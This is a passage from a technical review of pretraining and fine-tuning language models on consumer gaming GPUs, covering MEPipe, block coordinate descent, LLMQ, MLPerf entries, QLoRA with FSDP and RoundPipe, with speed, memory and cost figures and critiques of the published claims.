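| 34 billion | 17.04 | 102 | 16.17 | 214 |

Two RTX 4090s matched the speed of one A100 to within about 5% for every model. The team calculated that 116 TFLOP/s was 35% utilization by dividing it by the RTX 4090's 330 TFLOP/s for 16-bit accumulation. But the runs accumulated in 32 bits, at which the card is half as fast.

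Sun and colleagues conclude that the gaming cluster is 2.5 times as cost-effective. They measured the speeds, but the cost advantage comes entirely from the purchase price of the servers. They put the October 2024 price of a server at $30,000 with eight RTX 4090s and $150,000 with eight A100s. At those prices, the gaming cluster would cost $240,000 and the A100 cluster $600,000. The advantage would disappear if an RTX 4090 server cost $75,000. The gaming cards also draw more power, with a combined rated maximum of 28.8 kilowatts, compared with 12.8 kilowatts for the A100s. The team estimates that at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the A100s would need about 24 years to make up for their higher price through lower electricity bills.

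The 34-billion-parameter model barely fit in memory. The master weights and optimizer state, split across all 64 cards, took up 6.4 GB on each. The working weights and gradients took up another 8.5 GB, even with the layers spread over 16 cards instead of eight. After temporary buffers, about 5 GB remained for activations. Three of the four other schedules ran out of memory, and the fourth had to recompute activations. MEPipe avoided recomputation by cutting each sequence into 16 slices of only 256 tokens.

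By the same arithmetic, a 70-billion-parameter model with its layers spread over 32 cards would take up about 22 GB of each card's 24 GB before storing any activations. A larger cluster would leave more memory free on each card, because each would hold a smaller share of the optimizer state.

### Imitating 2,048 cards

A speed test on 64 cards is by itself a poor guide to the speed of a cluster of thousands, because the larger cluster has to divide a batch of limited size among many more cards. Sun and colleagues reproduced this effect on 64 cards by shrinking the batch. They assumed a limit of 1,024 sequences per update, the number used for Llama 2, for a cluster of any size. Each card would then process two sequences per update in a cluster of 512 cards, but only the equivalent of half a sequence in a cluster of 2,048. On 64 cards, batches of 128, 64 and 32 sequences give each card the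 same work as in clusters of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 cards.

| Cluster imitated | Sequences per update on 64 cards | Seconds per update | TFLOP/s per card | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 cards | 128 | 5.85 | 116 | Published |
| 1,024 cards | 64 | about 3.2 | about 106 | Estimated from idle time |
| 2,048 cards | 32 | about 1.9 | about 90 | Derived from a published speedup |

The team timed all three cases for the 13-billion-parameter model but reported the two smaller batches mainly as speedups over other schedules. For 32 sequences, the fastest other schedule took 3.2 seconds and MEPipe was 1.68 times as fast, which gives 1.9 seconds. (The abstract and the chart give the speedup as 1.68, but the body of the paper gives it as 1.86 in two places.) The figure for 1,024 cards is based on the assumption that only the idle share of the pipeline changes. The same assumption also gives 1.9 seconds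 for 2,048 cards, so it seems accurate enough.

Four times as many cards would therefore train about 3.1 times as fast. Luo and colleagues measured a similar speedup of 3.2 times when they went from 24 to 96 real cards.

However, the imitation leaves out the exchange of gradients across a large network. On the test cluster, only eight cards held the same part of the model, few enough to fit in one server. On 2,048 cards, 256 would hold each part and would have to sum their gradients across at least 32 servers. For 13 billion parameters divided into eight parts, each server would have to send about 6.3 GB per update, which would take half a second over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the cards could not compute during the transfer, an update would take 2.4 seconds instead of 1.9, and the speed would fall from 90 to about 71 TFLOP/s per card. A faster network would reduce the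 loss. The imitation also slightly understates the speed in one respect, because the cards in a real large cluster would have more free memory.

A test on 64 cards also cannot show how hardware failures would affect a much larger cluster. Sun and colleagues estimate, from others' figures rather than their own measurements, that a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to failures. The failure rate, about one every 12 hours, comes from Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a model Meta trained on about a thousand A100s. The recovery time of a few minutes comes from other groups' work on saving the training state in memory instead of on disk.

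The estimate has some room for error because a ten-minute recovery every 12 hours takes only 1.4% of the time. Gaming cards could fail three times as often as A100s and the loss would still be below 5%. But nobody in the study checked whether they fail that often. Nvidia designed the cards for desktop computers, and constant use in eight-card servers may wear them out faster.

### Updating one block at a time

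MEPipe reorders the calculations without changing the training method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do change the method in *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*. They use block coordinate descent, dividing a model's layers into three blocks and training one block at a time while the other two stay frozen.

Freezing two-thirds of the parameters halves the memory for the training state. The team trained in 32-bit precision throughout, which takes 16 bytes per active parameter, the same as ordinary mixed-precision training. A frozen parameter needs only the 4 bytes for its weight, so the average is 8 bytes.

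The method also reduces the arithmetic in each update, because frozen layers need no weight gradients. When the active block is near the output, the backward pass can stop at that block. The frozen layers before it always give the same result for the same text, so the cards can compute those results once and store them as a new dataset. However, training takes more updates, since each one improves only a third of the model.

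Liu and colleagues had 32 RTX 4090s in four servers. Ordinary training of a 20-billion-parameter model took 6.4 seconds per update on all 32 cards. Their method took 3.6 seconds on 16 cards, which is 28% as much card time. They did not train this model to completion, because full runs at 10 and 20 billion parameters would have cost nearly $100,000. Instead, they scaled up the time per update to account for the extra updates that smaller models had needed, which they put at 1.39 times as many on average and 2.89 times in the worst case. They estimate from this that the method would cut the cost of training the 20-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s by 68% on average and 28% in the worst case.

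The average is misleading for language models. According to the published counts, it combines three small image-recognition networks with two runs of a 150-million-parameter language model. The image networks needed fewer updates than in ordinary training, while the language model needed 2.1 and 2.8 times as many. In the team's six comparisons at 2 and 7 billion parameters, the language models needed 2.3 times as many on average. A language model would therefore probably need closer to the worst-case estimate.

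The costs that the team measured on RTX 4090s, using at most eight cards, are much less impressive. According to the abstract, the method reduces the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on these cards to about 2.6% of the usual amount, but in the results the cost fell by only about 2.4%, from $3.37 to $3.29. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from $6.08 to $7.30.

The team also reports large savings from moving training from A100s to RTX 4090s, but the use of 32-bit precision exaggerates them. The paper lists the RTX 4090 at 82.6 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the A100 at 19.5, but the A100 is faster in BF16.

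Liu and colleagues state that their method keeps the same accuracy, but their tests do not establish this for pretraining. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the small language model reached 6.63 with the block method and 6.60 with ordinary training. On WebText2, a collection of web pages, it reached 30.7 with the block method, even after twice as many updates, and 28.7 with ordinary training.

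At 2 and 7 billion parameters, the block method did better in five of the six comparisons. However, the datasets were very small, and the models had learned little that carried over to new text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way had a final perplexity of about 67 on Wikipedia text, although its reported loss was only 0.16. If that is the loss on the training text, the model had nearly memorised that text. In such a test, a method that learns the training text less thoroughly can easily look as good or better.

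### Earlier clusters

Researchers began testing clusters of cheaper cards before the RTX 4090 existed. *HetPipe* (2020) describes a way to combine pipeline and data parallelism on weak cards of different types. In *Galvatron* (2022), Miao, Wang and colleagues presented software that searches for the best way to divide a model among cards. They tested it on two servers with a total of 16 RTX TITANs, older Nvidia cards with 24 GB of memory each. The models they trained on these cards had at most about 1 billion parameters. For models with 10 billion parameters, they used 64 A100s.

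In *Galvatron*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on RTX 4090s as well as A100s and H100s. It ran at up to 1.26 to 1.47 times the speed of other training software. These ratios are useful for choosing software but do not measure how fast the cards ran.

The largest early test took place at China's National University of Defense Technology. In *Merak*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) timed the training of models with 1.4 to 20 billion parameters on 64 RTX 3090s in 16 servers, averaging over 100 updates. Their software was up to 1.61 times as fast as the best alternative.

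The 20-billion-parameter model needed at least 32 cards, and going from 32 to 64 reduced the speed per card by only 3.3%. Lai and colleagues doubled the batch along with the number of cards, so each card had as much work as before. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the much larger slowdown in MEPipe's imitation of larger clusters. A developer can keep enlarging the batch only until it becomes too large to be useful.

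Unlike the Tsinghua teams, Lai and colleagues used tensor parallelism for their two largest models. They split each small batch in half so that the cards could compute on one half while exchanging results for the other. Communication also slows the RTX 3090 less than the RTX 4090, because the 3090 computes more slowly. Even so, eight RTX 3090s in two servers reached only about a fifth of their peak speed in one test. They processed 7.7 sequences of 1,024 tokens per second with a 2.5-billion-parameter model, which works out at about 15 TFLOP/s per card.

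*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes a newer pipeline scheduling method for RTX 4090s, tested on a single server with eight of the cards.

### Convergence, stability and weeks of running

MEPipe's test of a 13-billion-parameter model ran for 100 updates, which took about ten minutes at the measured speed. Training that model on 240 billion tokens, which requires about as much arithmetic as training Puro-2B did, would take the same cluster 31 days if it maintained that speed throughout.

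MEPipe performs the same calculations as ordinary training in a different order, so the model should learn equally well. That can't be assumed for block coordinate descent, and fast updates are of little use if the model needs three times as many of them or ends up worse.

Numerical stability is less certain. Sun and colleagues ran their tests in 16-bit precision and warn that training in the FP16 format is prone to producing numbers too large or too small to represent. The remedies they mention, extra normalization and smaller gradients in the first layer, alter the model or its training. The newer BF16 format covers a much wider range of values and runs at the same speed on an RTX 4090, so a full run could probably avoid the problem by using it. But instability may appear only after thousands of updates, and a test of 100 updates would miss it.

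Keeping the cluster running may be harder. All cards have to finish an update before any can start the next, so one slow or broken server delays the others. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this problem on a cluster of 504 B200s, which are recent data-centre accelerators. The cluster's operators train on 60 servers and keep three in reserve. A gaming cluster of the same speed would need many more cards and servers, each of which could stop the job. Even the published times for the Puro-2B run leave out any interruptions, so they don't provide a failure rate for gaming cards.

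## Pretraining experiments on a single machine

A single machine with a few gaming cards needs no network between servers and has few parts that can fail. Its results are a baseline for clusters, because a cluster is worth building only if it can train something that one machine could not finish in a reasonable time. Much of the work on getting the most from a single machine comes from university researchers, because they often have only one.

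### Small academic budgets

Geiping and Goldstein (2022), in *Cramming*, asked how good a language model one consumer card could train in a day. Like Google's BERT, their model filled in words hidden from a text and could not write new text. After reconsidering almost every part of the training procedure, they came close to BERT's performance. They also found that results improved with computation in much the same way as in far larger experiments. An RTX 3090 running at half its peak rate performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations in a day, less than a five-thousandth of the number used to train Puro-2B.

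By 2024, researchers were considering models of a billion parameters or more. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about the hardware they could use and spent 2,000 GPU-hours looking for the fastest training settings on it. One of their test cases was Pythia-1B, an open model that originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. They found that four GPUs could reproduce it in 18 days, which reduces the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. The study covered a range of university hardware, so the 18-day figure is not necessarily a result for gaming cards.

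Memory was the harder problem for larger models. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced memory use by compressing the gradients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, the method might project the gradient onto 1,024 directions. Adam's two running averages then cover only the projected gradient and take up a quarter of the space. Adam computes its update in this smaller form, and the method expands the result to update the full matrix. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this saved 9.6 GB of memory compared with a version of Adam that stores its averages in 8 bits. Updating each layer as soon as its gradient was ready, and then discarding the gradient, saved another 13.5 GB.

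Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took 22 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090. This figure measures only memory, and it applies only if the card processes no more than about 500 tokens at a time. Because the card discards each gradient immediately, it can't add up gradients over many small batches. Each update would therefore use only about 500 tokens, compared with the half million or more that is normal in pretraining. Recomputing activations, which the test did not do, would leave room for more tokens. A successor, *GaLore 2* (2025), applies the method to large-scale pretraining.

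### How LLMQ fits 7 billion parameters on a 16 GB card

Schultheis and Alistarh, of the research institute IST Austria, published LLMQ in December 2025. It keeps the standard training algorithm and saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits and moving them off the card when not in use. One of their test machines had an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. At the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 112 GB, seven times what the card has.

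Without special measures, the card could train a model of 0.5 billion parameters on six sequences at a time, but it ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. LLMQ therefore recomputes activations instead of storing them all. The user can recompute only the operations between the matrix products, which take little compute, or keep one set of values per layer and recompute everything else. The program also saves the largest value in each array from the first pass, so that it can scale the numbers for FP8 without searching the whole array again.

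With recomputation and 16-bit averages, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fits with 2 sequences at a time. Moving the averages to the server's main memory raises this to 12. The 3-billion-parameter model requires moving the master weights as well, which allows 8 sequences, or 10 if the remaining activations are also moved.

At that point, two temporary arrays take up much of the space. One holds the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, and the other is working space for the backward pass of attention. The second is large because Schultheis and Alistarh wanted repeated runs on the same machine to give identical results. LLMQ computes both in pieces, which raises the limit for the 3-billion-parameter model from 10 sequences to 24.

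Offloading also slows training less when the card processes more sequences at once. The card has to fetch a layer's weights for each pass regardless of batch size, so a larger batch gives it more arithmetic to do during the next transfer. LLMQ can therefore offload the gradients too. The card then needs space for only two layers, one being computed and one in transit. The 7-billion-parameter model fits with this setup, and the fastest configuration processed 32 sequences at a time.

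The main memory now holds nearly everything. Schultheis and Alistarh count 42 GB for the master weights and averages, 7 GB for the FP8 weights and 5 GB for activations. The total is 54 GB, which is near the limit of a high-end gaming PC. Their count seems to omit the gradients, which would add as much as 14 GB. A solid-state drive could hold more, but it is roughly ten times slower than main memory, so the card would have to wait for data.

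### Copying between four cards

With four RTX 4090s, LLMQ can also divide the training state between the cards. It makes sense to slice the weights before the gradients, the reverse of the usual sharding order, because LLMQ keeps the sliced weights in main memory, where every card can read them. The weights need uploading only once per update, in FP8, at one byte each, whereas the cards have to exchange sliced gradients, at two bytes each, after every small batch.

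The output layer and the token embedding table are exceptions. They are large and take longer to exchange than an ordinary layer, so every card keeps a full copy of both and synchronizes their gradients once per update.

The largest gain came from the way the cards move data. Nvidia's standard communication library runs on the same processors that do the arithmetic, and on these machines it left much of the PCIe link's capacity unused. Graphics cards also contain copy engines, separate circuits that do nothing but move data. Fetching weights is pure copying, so LLMQ simply hands it to the copy engines. Summing gradients is more difficult because a copy engine cannot add. LLMQ splits the job into three steps:

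1. Each card adds its own gradients for the slice it is responsible for to a running total. That part of its buffer is now free.
2. The copy engines pass the other pieces between the cards in rounds. Every piece that leaves a card frees the space for the next one to arrive. Meanwhile, the card's processors work on the backward pass of the next layer.
3. When that layer is done, each card adds the pieces it has received to its total.

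For a 14-billion-parameter model in FP8, using the copy engines only for gradients raised the speed from 4,300 to 5,300 tokens per second, and using them only for weights raised it to 6,300. Using them for both raised it to 7,800. In BF16, using them for both raised the speed by about the same proportion, from 2,900 to 5,200.

A comparison with LLaMA-Factory, another training program, also suggests that communication is the main difference. LLMQ was only 8% faster for a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 on one RTX 4090, but twice as fast for a 14-billion-parameter model on four cards. At 32 billion parameters, LLaMA-Factory ran out of memory.

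### Speeds and utilization

The table gives LLMQ's speeds in FP8, in tokens per second, with MFU in brackets. Each update used about half a million tokens.

| Parameters | One RTX 5060 Ti | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5,700 (67%) | 20,000 (69%) | 71,000 (60%) | 81,000 (31%) |
| 7 billion | 1,400 (70%) | 4,300 (61%) | 16,500 (58%) | 21,000 (34%) |
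| 14 billion | – | 2,000 (55%) | 7,800 (54%) | 10,000 (31%) |
| 32 billion | – | – | 3,400 (51%) | 4,200 (29%) |

Four RTX 4090s trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models almost four times as fast as one, so the lack of a direct connection between the cards slowed training very little once LLMQ had worked around it. The cheapest card has the highest utilization at 7 billion parameters because it computes about a third as fast as an RTX 4090 but has an equally fast link, which makes transfers easier to hide behind computation. Its utilization figure of 70% is slightly too high, since the card exceeded its official peak by 8% in a separate test.

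Schultheis and Alistarh stress that the gaming cards were much more efficient than the professional L40S cards, but the L40S machine was faster at every model size in the table, by 24% at 32 billion parameters. The L40S's efficiency looks low partly because it is calculated from Nvidia's advertised peak of 362 TFLOP/s in BF16. The card reached only about 270 TFLOP/s in a single large matrix multiplication, probably because of limits on heat or power. Measured against that speed, its 29% efficiency would be about 39%. The RTX 4090 slightly exceeded its advertised peak in the same test.

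These figures also allow a rough check on whether clustering slows each card. In BF16, the 14-billion-parameter model ran at 67% utilization on four RTX 4090s, or about 111 TFLOP/s per card. Sun and colleagues measured 116 with MEPipe for a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 of the same cards. The software and servers differed, but there is no sign that the larger system was slower per card. Its 64 cards also had the advantage of enough combined memory to hold the training state without offloading.

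### The model that LLMQ trained

Schultheis and Alistarh pretrained a much smaller model than those in the speed tests. It had 1.5 billion parameters and a design similar to Alibaba's Qwen models, and they trained it on four RTX 4090s with 10 billion tokens from ClimbMix, a public dataset. They then trained it on 30 billion tokens, but only in FP8, because of the time involved. At the measured 71,000 tokens per second, the shorter run would take 39 hours and the longer one just under five days.

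The experiment compared number formats. An 8-bit number can have more precision or more range. Schultheis and Alistarh found that with the more precise format throughout, the error on held-out text stayed close to that of the BF16 run, while the format with more range did slightly worse. This contradicts the usual advice to use the format with more range for gradients. They report no benchmark scores, so the experiment shows that the program trains correctly but not how useful the model is.

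The LLMQ paper also warns that low precision sometimes works in short runs but fails in longer ones. The much longer Puro-2B run showed no obvious damage from FP8, but it used a separate scale for every small group of numbers, whereas LLMQ uses one scale for an entire array. Puro-2B's success is therefore only partial evidence that LLMQ's approach would work in a long run.

### Fitting a model and finishing its training

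The 30-billion-token run reached the usual efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The table below applies the same ratio to the larger models, using the speeds measured on four RTX 4090s.

| Parameters | Tokens (billions) | Total FLOP | Time on four RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.9 days |
| 7 billion | 140 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 98 days |
| 14 billion | 280 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.1 years |
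| 32 billion | 640 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6.0 years |

For the largest model, the calculation is

640 × 10⁹ ÷ 3,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸ seconds

or about six years without a single interruption. The 32-billion-parameter model has 21 times as many parameters as the one that Schultheis and Alistarh trained, but training it would take about 450 times as much arithmetic. A larger model needs more operations for each token and also more tokens, so the total grows with the square of its size. Memory grows only in proportion to size, and offloading can replace the card's memory with cheaper memory at a modest cost in speed. No such substitute exists for arithmetic. This is why a model can fit on a machine that has no realistic chance of training it.

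Schultheis and Alistarh describe LLMQ as software for people with very little computing power and do not expect training runs to go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Their example of a long run, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, would take about five weeks and use a seventh of the text used for Puro-2B.

The program is more immediately useful for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K mathematics problems in about half an hour on one RTX 4090, or an hour and a half on the RTX 5060 Ti. The model's score without worked examples rose from 6% to about 36%. Pretraining a model of that size on 140 billion tokens would take more than a year on the RTX 4090 and more than three years on the RTX 5060 Ti.

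A cluster, then, would mainly shorten training. Twenty-four machines with four RTX 4090s each (96 cards) could in principle train the 32-billion-parameter model in three months instead of six years. They would have to sum 64 GB of gradients before each update. If an update used 4 million tokens, each machine would compute for about 49 seconds and then send about 123 GB. Sending that much data would take another 10 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, as in the MEPipe cluster, and would extend the three months to about three and a half. LLMQ runs only within one server, and RoundPipe's published test also used just one, so someone would have to write and test the software for training across machines.

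### MLPerf results

In all of these experiments, the research teams chose their own models, settings and measurements. MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, by contrast has common rules, and MLCommons (2025) describes it as open-source and peer-reviewed. It measures how long an entrant takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, that level is 75.90% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*.

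Gaming cards have appeared in at least two rounds of the MLPerf Training benchmark. In June 2024, a machine with six Nvidia RTX 4090s trained ResNet-50 about 37% faster than one with six AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTXs, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MLPerf Training V4.0 is Out and Very Boring*. Both entries almost certainly came from tiny corp, a small American company that develops its own training software. In a statement reproduced in AIwire's *MLPerf Training 4.0* (2024), the company describes its ResNet-50 results on Nvidia and AMD hardware and says it was the first to enter the benchmark with AMD chips. Entries in June 2025 included the same two types of card, according to XPU.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas*. XPU.pub chose not to compare such varied desktop hardware.

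The 2024 result is good evidence that six gaming cards can complete a training job under rules set by an outside party. But ResNet-50 has only about 26 million parameters, so it fits easily on any of these cards, and training it doesn't involve the memory problems that LLMQ was designed to solve.

In its November 2025 round, MLPerf replaced BERT with a more relevant test, pretraining Llama 3.1 8B. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) does not list Tiny corp among the entrants for that round. Tiny corp returned in June 2026 and ran the Llama test, but on AMD's MI350 data-centre accelerators. None of the entrants' statements in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) mentions a gaming card.

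The closest entry came from the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean testing and standards body. It ran the Llama test in FP8 on a server with eight Blackwell cards that, like RTX 5090s, communicate only over PCIe 5. Each card has 96 GB of memory, so they are probably RTX PRO 6000s, the professional cards built on the RTX 5090's chip. They should be considerably faster at this job than eight RTX 5090s because they have three times the memory and no restriction on direct transfers or accumulation.

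## Fine-tuning 70-billion-parameter models on 24 GB cards

In March 2024, the small research company Answer.AI released free software that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with two RTX 3090s or 4090s. The announcement, *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), is probably the best-known claim about training on gaming cards. The training state of such a model takes up 1,120 GB at the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill 47 of these cards.

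Answer.AI avoided most of that by combining two existing methods, QLoRA and FSDP. Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington had developed QLoRA to fine-tune large models on a single card. FSDP is Meta's software for splitting a model across several cards. Dettmers also worked on the project, as did two engineers from Hugging Face, which maintains much of the open-source software for language models.

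### Training a small addition to each matrix

QLoRA builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method from 2021. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Many of the matrices in Meta's Llama 2 70B have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. For one of these, B might have 8,192 rows and 64 columns, and A 64 rows and 8,192 columns. The product BA is as large as W, but it can change W in only 64 independent directions, a number known as its rank. W contains 67.1 million numbers. B and A together contain 2 × 8,192 × 64, or 1.05 million, which is 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until training begins to change it.

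Only the adapter matrices, B and A, need gradients and optimizer state. With rank-64 adapters on every matrix in its layers, Llama 2 70B has about 830 million trainable parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, their training state takes up 13 GB.

LoRA also reduces the arithmetic. Frozen weights need no gradient, which removes one of the two matrix products in each layer's backward pass, so each parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives the exact count for a square matrix of width N and an adapter of rank R as 2N² + 6NR multiplications, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. In the example above, LoRA needs 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

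### Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

LoRA still has to keep the original weights in memory. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, which is too much for five 24 GB cards. QLoRA stores them at 4 bits each, which reduces the total to 35 GB.

Dettmers's software library, bitsandbytes, scales each small group of weights to a fixed range and rounds every weight to one of the 16 values a 4-bit number can represent. These values are spaced on the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve. The card converts each matrix back to 16 bits before multiplying with it, so the format saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

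Ordinary training cannot improve weights stored this way, because a single update is usually much smaller than the gap between two levels. QLoRA leaves these weights fixed and trains only the adapters, which are stored in a more precise format. Dettmers and colleagues had used the method to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one card with 48 GB, twice the memory of a gaming card at the time.

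### The memory sum

The simplest way to use two cards is to put half of the layers on each, but then one card is always idle while the other works. FSDP instead gives each card half of every layer. The cards exchange their halves just before they need a layer and discard the borrowed half afterwards. They transfer the next layer while still computing the current one, so much of the transfer adds no extra time.

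Each card therefore permanently holds

70 billion × 0.5 bytes ÷ 2 = 17.5 GB

and has 6.5 GB left. That is less than it seems. At 16 bytes per parameter, each card's half of the rank-64 adapters would take up 6.6 GB, or 3.3 GB if every number in their training state used 16 bits. Even with recomputation, the card must also keep the input to each of the model's 80 layers, which comes to 2.7 GB for one sequence of 2,048 tokens. The layer in use, the next one on its way and a temporary 16-bit copy of a matrix need more than another gigabyte. By this count, even a single sequence doesn't quite fit.

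Answer.AI's developers describe offloading as absolutely necessary on gaming cards. In their 70-billion-parameter runs, the 4-bit weights stayed in the computer's main memory, and each card loaded its half of a layer when it was needed. Two cards are nearly enough because the weights would take up 17.5 GB on each, but the software did not keep them all on the cards at once.

### Making the two methods work together

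FSDP could not initially split a 4-bit model because it accepts only floating-point numbers, while most quantization libraries pack their weights into 8-bit integers, as Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu (2024) explain in *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs*. The solution was to label the same bits as floating-point numbers. Four 4-bit weights occupy 16 bits, which the software can present to FSDP as one BF16 number. The value of that number is meaningless, but FSDP only needs to copy it. The routine that unpacks the weights reads the original bits regardless of their label.

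This works only if nothing converts the number to another format on the way. If the label is a 32-bit format and the training software converts everything to 16 bits to save time, the rounding scrambles the eight weights stored in the number. The label therefore has to match the format the rest of the model uses.

Two other faults damaged the weights. Each group of 4-bit weights is useless without its scale factor, and FSDP did not carry the scale factors along when it split the model. The developers attached a copy of them to the layer, where FSDP left it untouched. Also, bitsandbytes automatically quantized a layer whenever it moved to a card. Offloading moves layers constantly, so the library kept quantizing weights that were already in 4 bits until the pretrained model was effectively random. The developers added a marker that records whether a layer has already been quantized.

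Loading the model was the last difficulty. By default, FSDP loads a full copy of the model into main memory for each card, which would take 280 GB for two cards at 16 bits. Answer.AI's software quantizes one layer at a time and keeps only one copy of the weights. It still needs slightly more than 128 GB of main memory at the start and about 110 GB during training, far more than an ordinary gaming computer has.

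### Speed on two cards

*Benchmarking QLoRA+FSDP* (Whitaker, Warner and Turgutlu, 2024) timed the software on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 2.1 million tokens in total. Every run in the table used QLoRA and split the model between two cards.

| Model | Offloading | Sequences per card | Two RTX 3090s (seconds) | Two RTX 4090s (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 10 | 936 | 466 |
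| Yi 34B | No | 2 | 5,041 | 2,072 |
| Yi 34B | Yes | 4 | 4,830 | 2,061 |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 2 | 11,795 | 4,399 |

For the largest model, the RTX 4090s processed 477 tokens per second and the RTX 3090s processed 178. At four operations per parameter per token, each RTX 4090 performed about 67 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or 40% of its peak. The speed gap is partly due to the computer that held the RTX 3090s. It was Whitaker's own and had an older motherboard with slow PCIe connections, and he had limited each card to 280 watts.

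Offloading barely slowed the 34-billion-parameter test because it made room for twice as many sequences, which made up for the extra transfers. At 70 billion parameters, memory use peaked at 14.9 GB per card. Whitaker's first attempt at that size crashed because the 128 GB of main memory filled up, so he had to set aside 10 GB of disk space for the overflow.

Four rented H100s did the same job in 667 seconds, 6.6 times as fast as the two RTX 4090s, and cost about $3.50. The slowest run would have cost about $2 at the $0.60 per hour that Answer.AI quoted for renting two RTX 3090s.

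These runs used dummy text, so they measured only speed and memory. Answer.AI says it had also trained several useful models with the software, but its announcement includes no scores for them.

Others soon adopted the method. In August 2024, Marie, who writes a newsletter about running AI on a small budget, fine-tuned the newer Llama 3.1 70B on two rented RTX 3090s. Axolotl, a popular fine-tuning program, added Answer.AI's code, and Hugging Face's *FSDP-QLoRA* documentation now describes the technique as a standard option that takes a few lines of settings.

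### RoundPipe: any card can run any stage

Later systems have trained all of a large model's weights on gaming cards, rather than only adapters. They keep the training state in main memory, as LLMQ does. RoundPipe, which a team at Tsinghua University published in April 2026, does this for a pipeline of eight RTX 4090s in one server.

In an ordinary pipeline, each card processes a fixed set of layers for the whole run. Under existing schedules, cards were idle for up to 30% of the time because the stages were uneven and because cards wait at the start and end of each batch. Puro-2B's developers evened out the stages by giving the last card fewer layers, but each card's share was still fixed.

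*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* points out that offloading removes the reason to give each card a fixed share of the layers. If a layer's weights are in main memory, they have to be copied to a card anyway, and it makes no difference which one. RoundPipe therefore assigns stages to the cards in turn. The first card runs the first stage on at least eight portions of the batch, the second card takes the next stage, and after the eighth card the rotation returns to the first. The backward pass continues the same rotation, so a card may compute gradients for layers that another card ran forward.

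The stages can also differ between the two directions. With recomputation, the backward pass through a layer takes about three times as long as the forward pass, so RoundPipe typically puts three layers in a forward stage and one in a backward stage. If all stages take equally long, the idle share for N cards, M portions of the batch and S stages is

N(N − 1) ÷ (MS + N(N − 1))

A 32-layer model has about 11 forward and 32 backward stages. With eight cards and 16 portions, the idle share is 56 ÷ (16 × 43 + 56), or 7.5%.

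As in LLMQ, a large enough batch gives the card time to receive the next weights while it computes. Eight sequences of 2,048 tokens require about 16,400 operations in the forward pass for every byte of weights, and an RTX 4090 at its peak performs about 5,200 operations in the time that PCIe 4 delivers one byte. The transfers can still slow training if they delay the activations that the next stage needs, so RoundPipe splits the weights into pieces and sends them in the gaps between activations. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, this was 1.15 times as fast as simply fetching the weights early.

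RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software for models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Part of that gain comes from training with weights that are one update old. The server's processor runs the optimizer, which is slow for a large model, so the cards start on the next batch before the new weights are ready. Without this delay, RoundPipe was 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast as the best existing software. Earlier studies found that the delay does not harm learning, but RoundPipe's speed tests averaged only ten updates, too few to confirm this.

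The RoundPipe team trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. It used LoRA at rank 32 for Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. None of the other programs could fit that model on the cards. The project's download page, *Large DNNs training framework for consumer GPUs*, gives the speeds for four of these five models.

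| Model | Training | One RTX 4090 (tokens/s) | Eight RTX 4090s (tokens/s) | Minimum main memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | All weights | 8,881 | 65,417 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All weights | 3,142 | 24,275 | 161 |
| Qwen3-32B | All weights | 740 | 5,516 | 653 |
| Qwen3-235B | LoRA | 480 | 1,820 | 502 |

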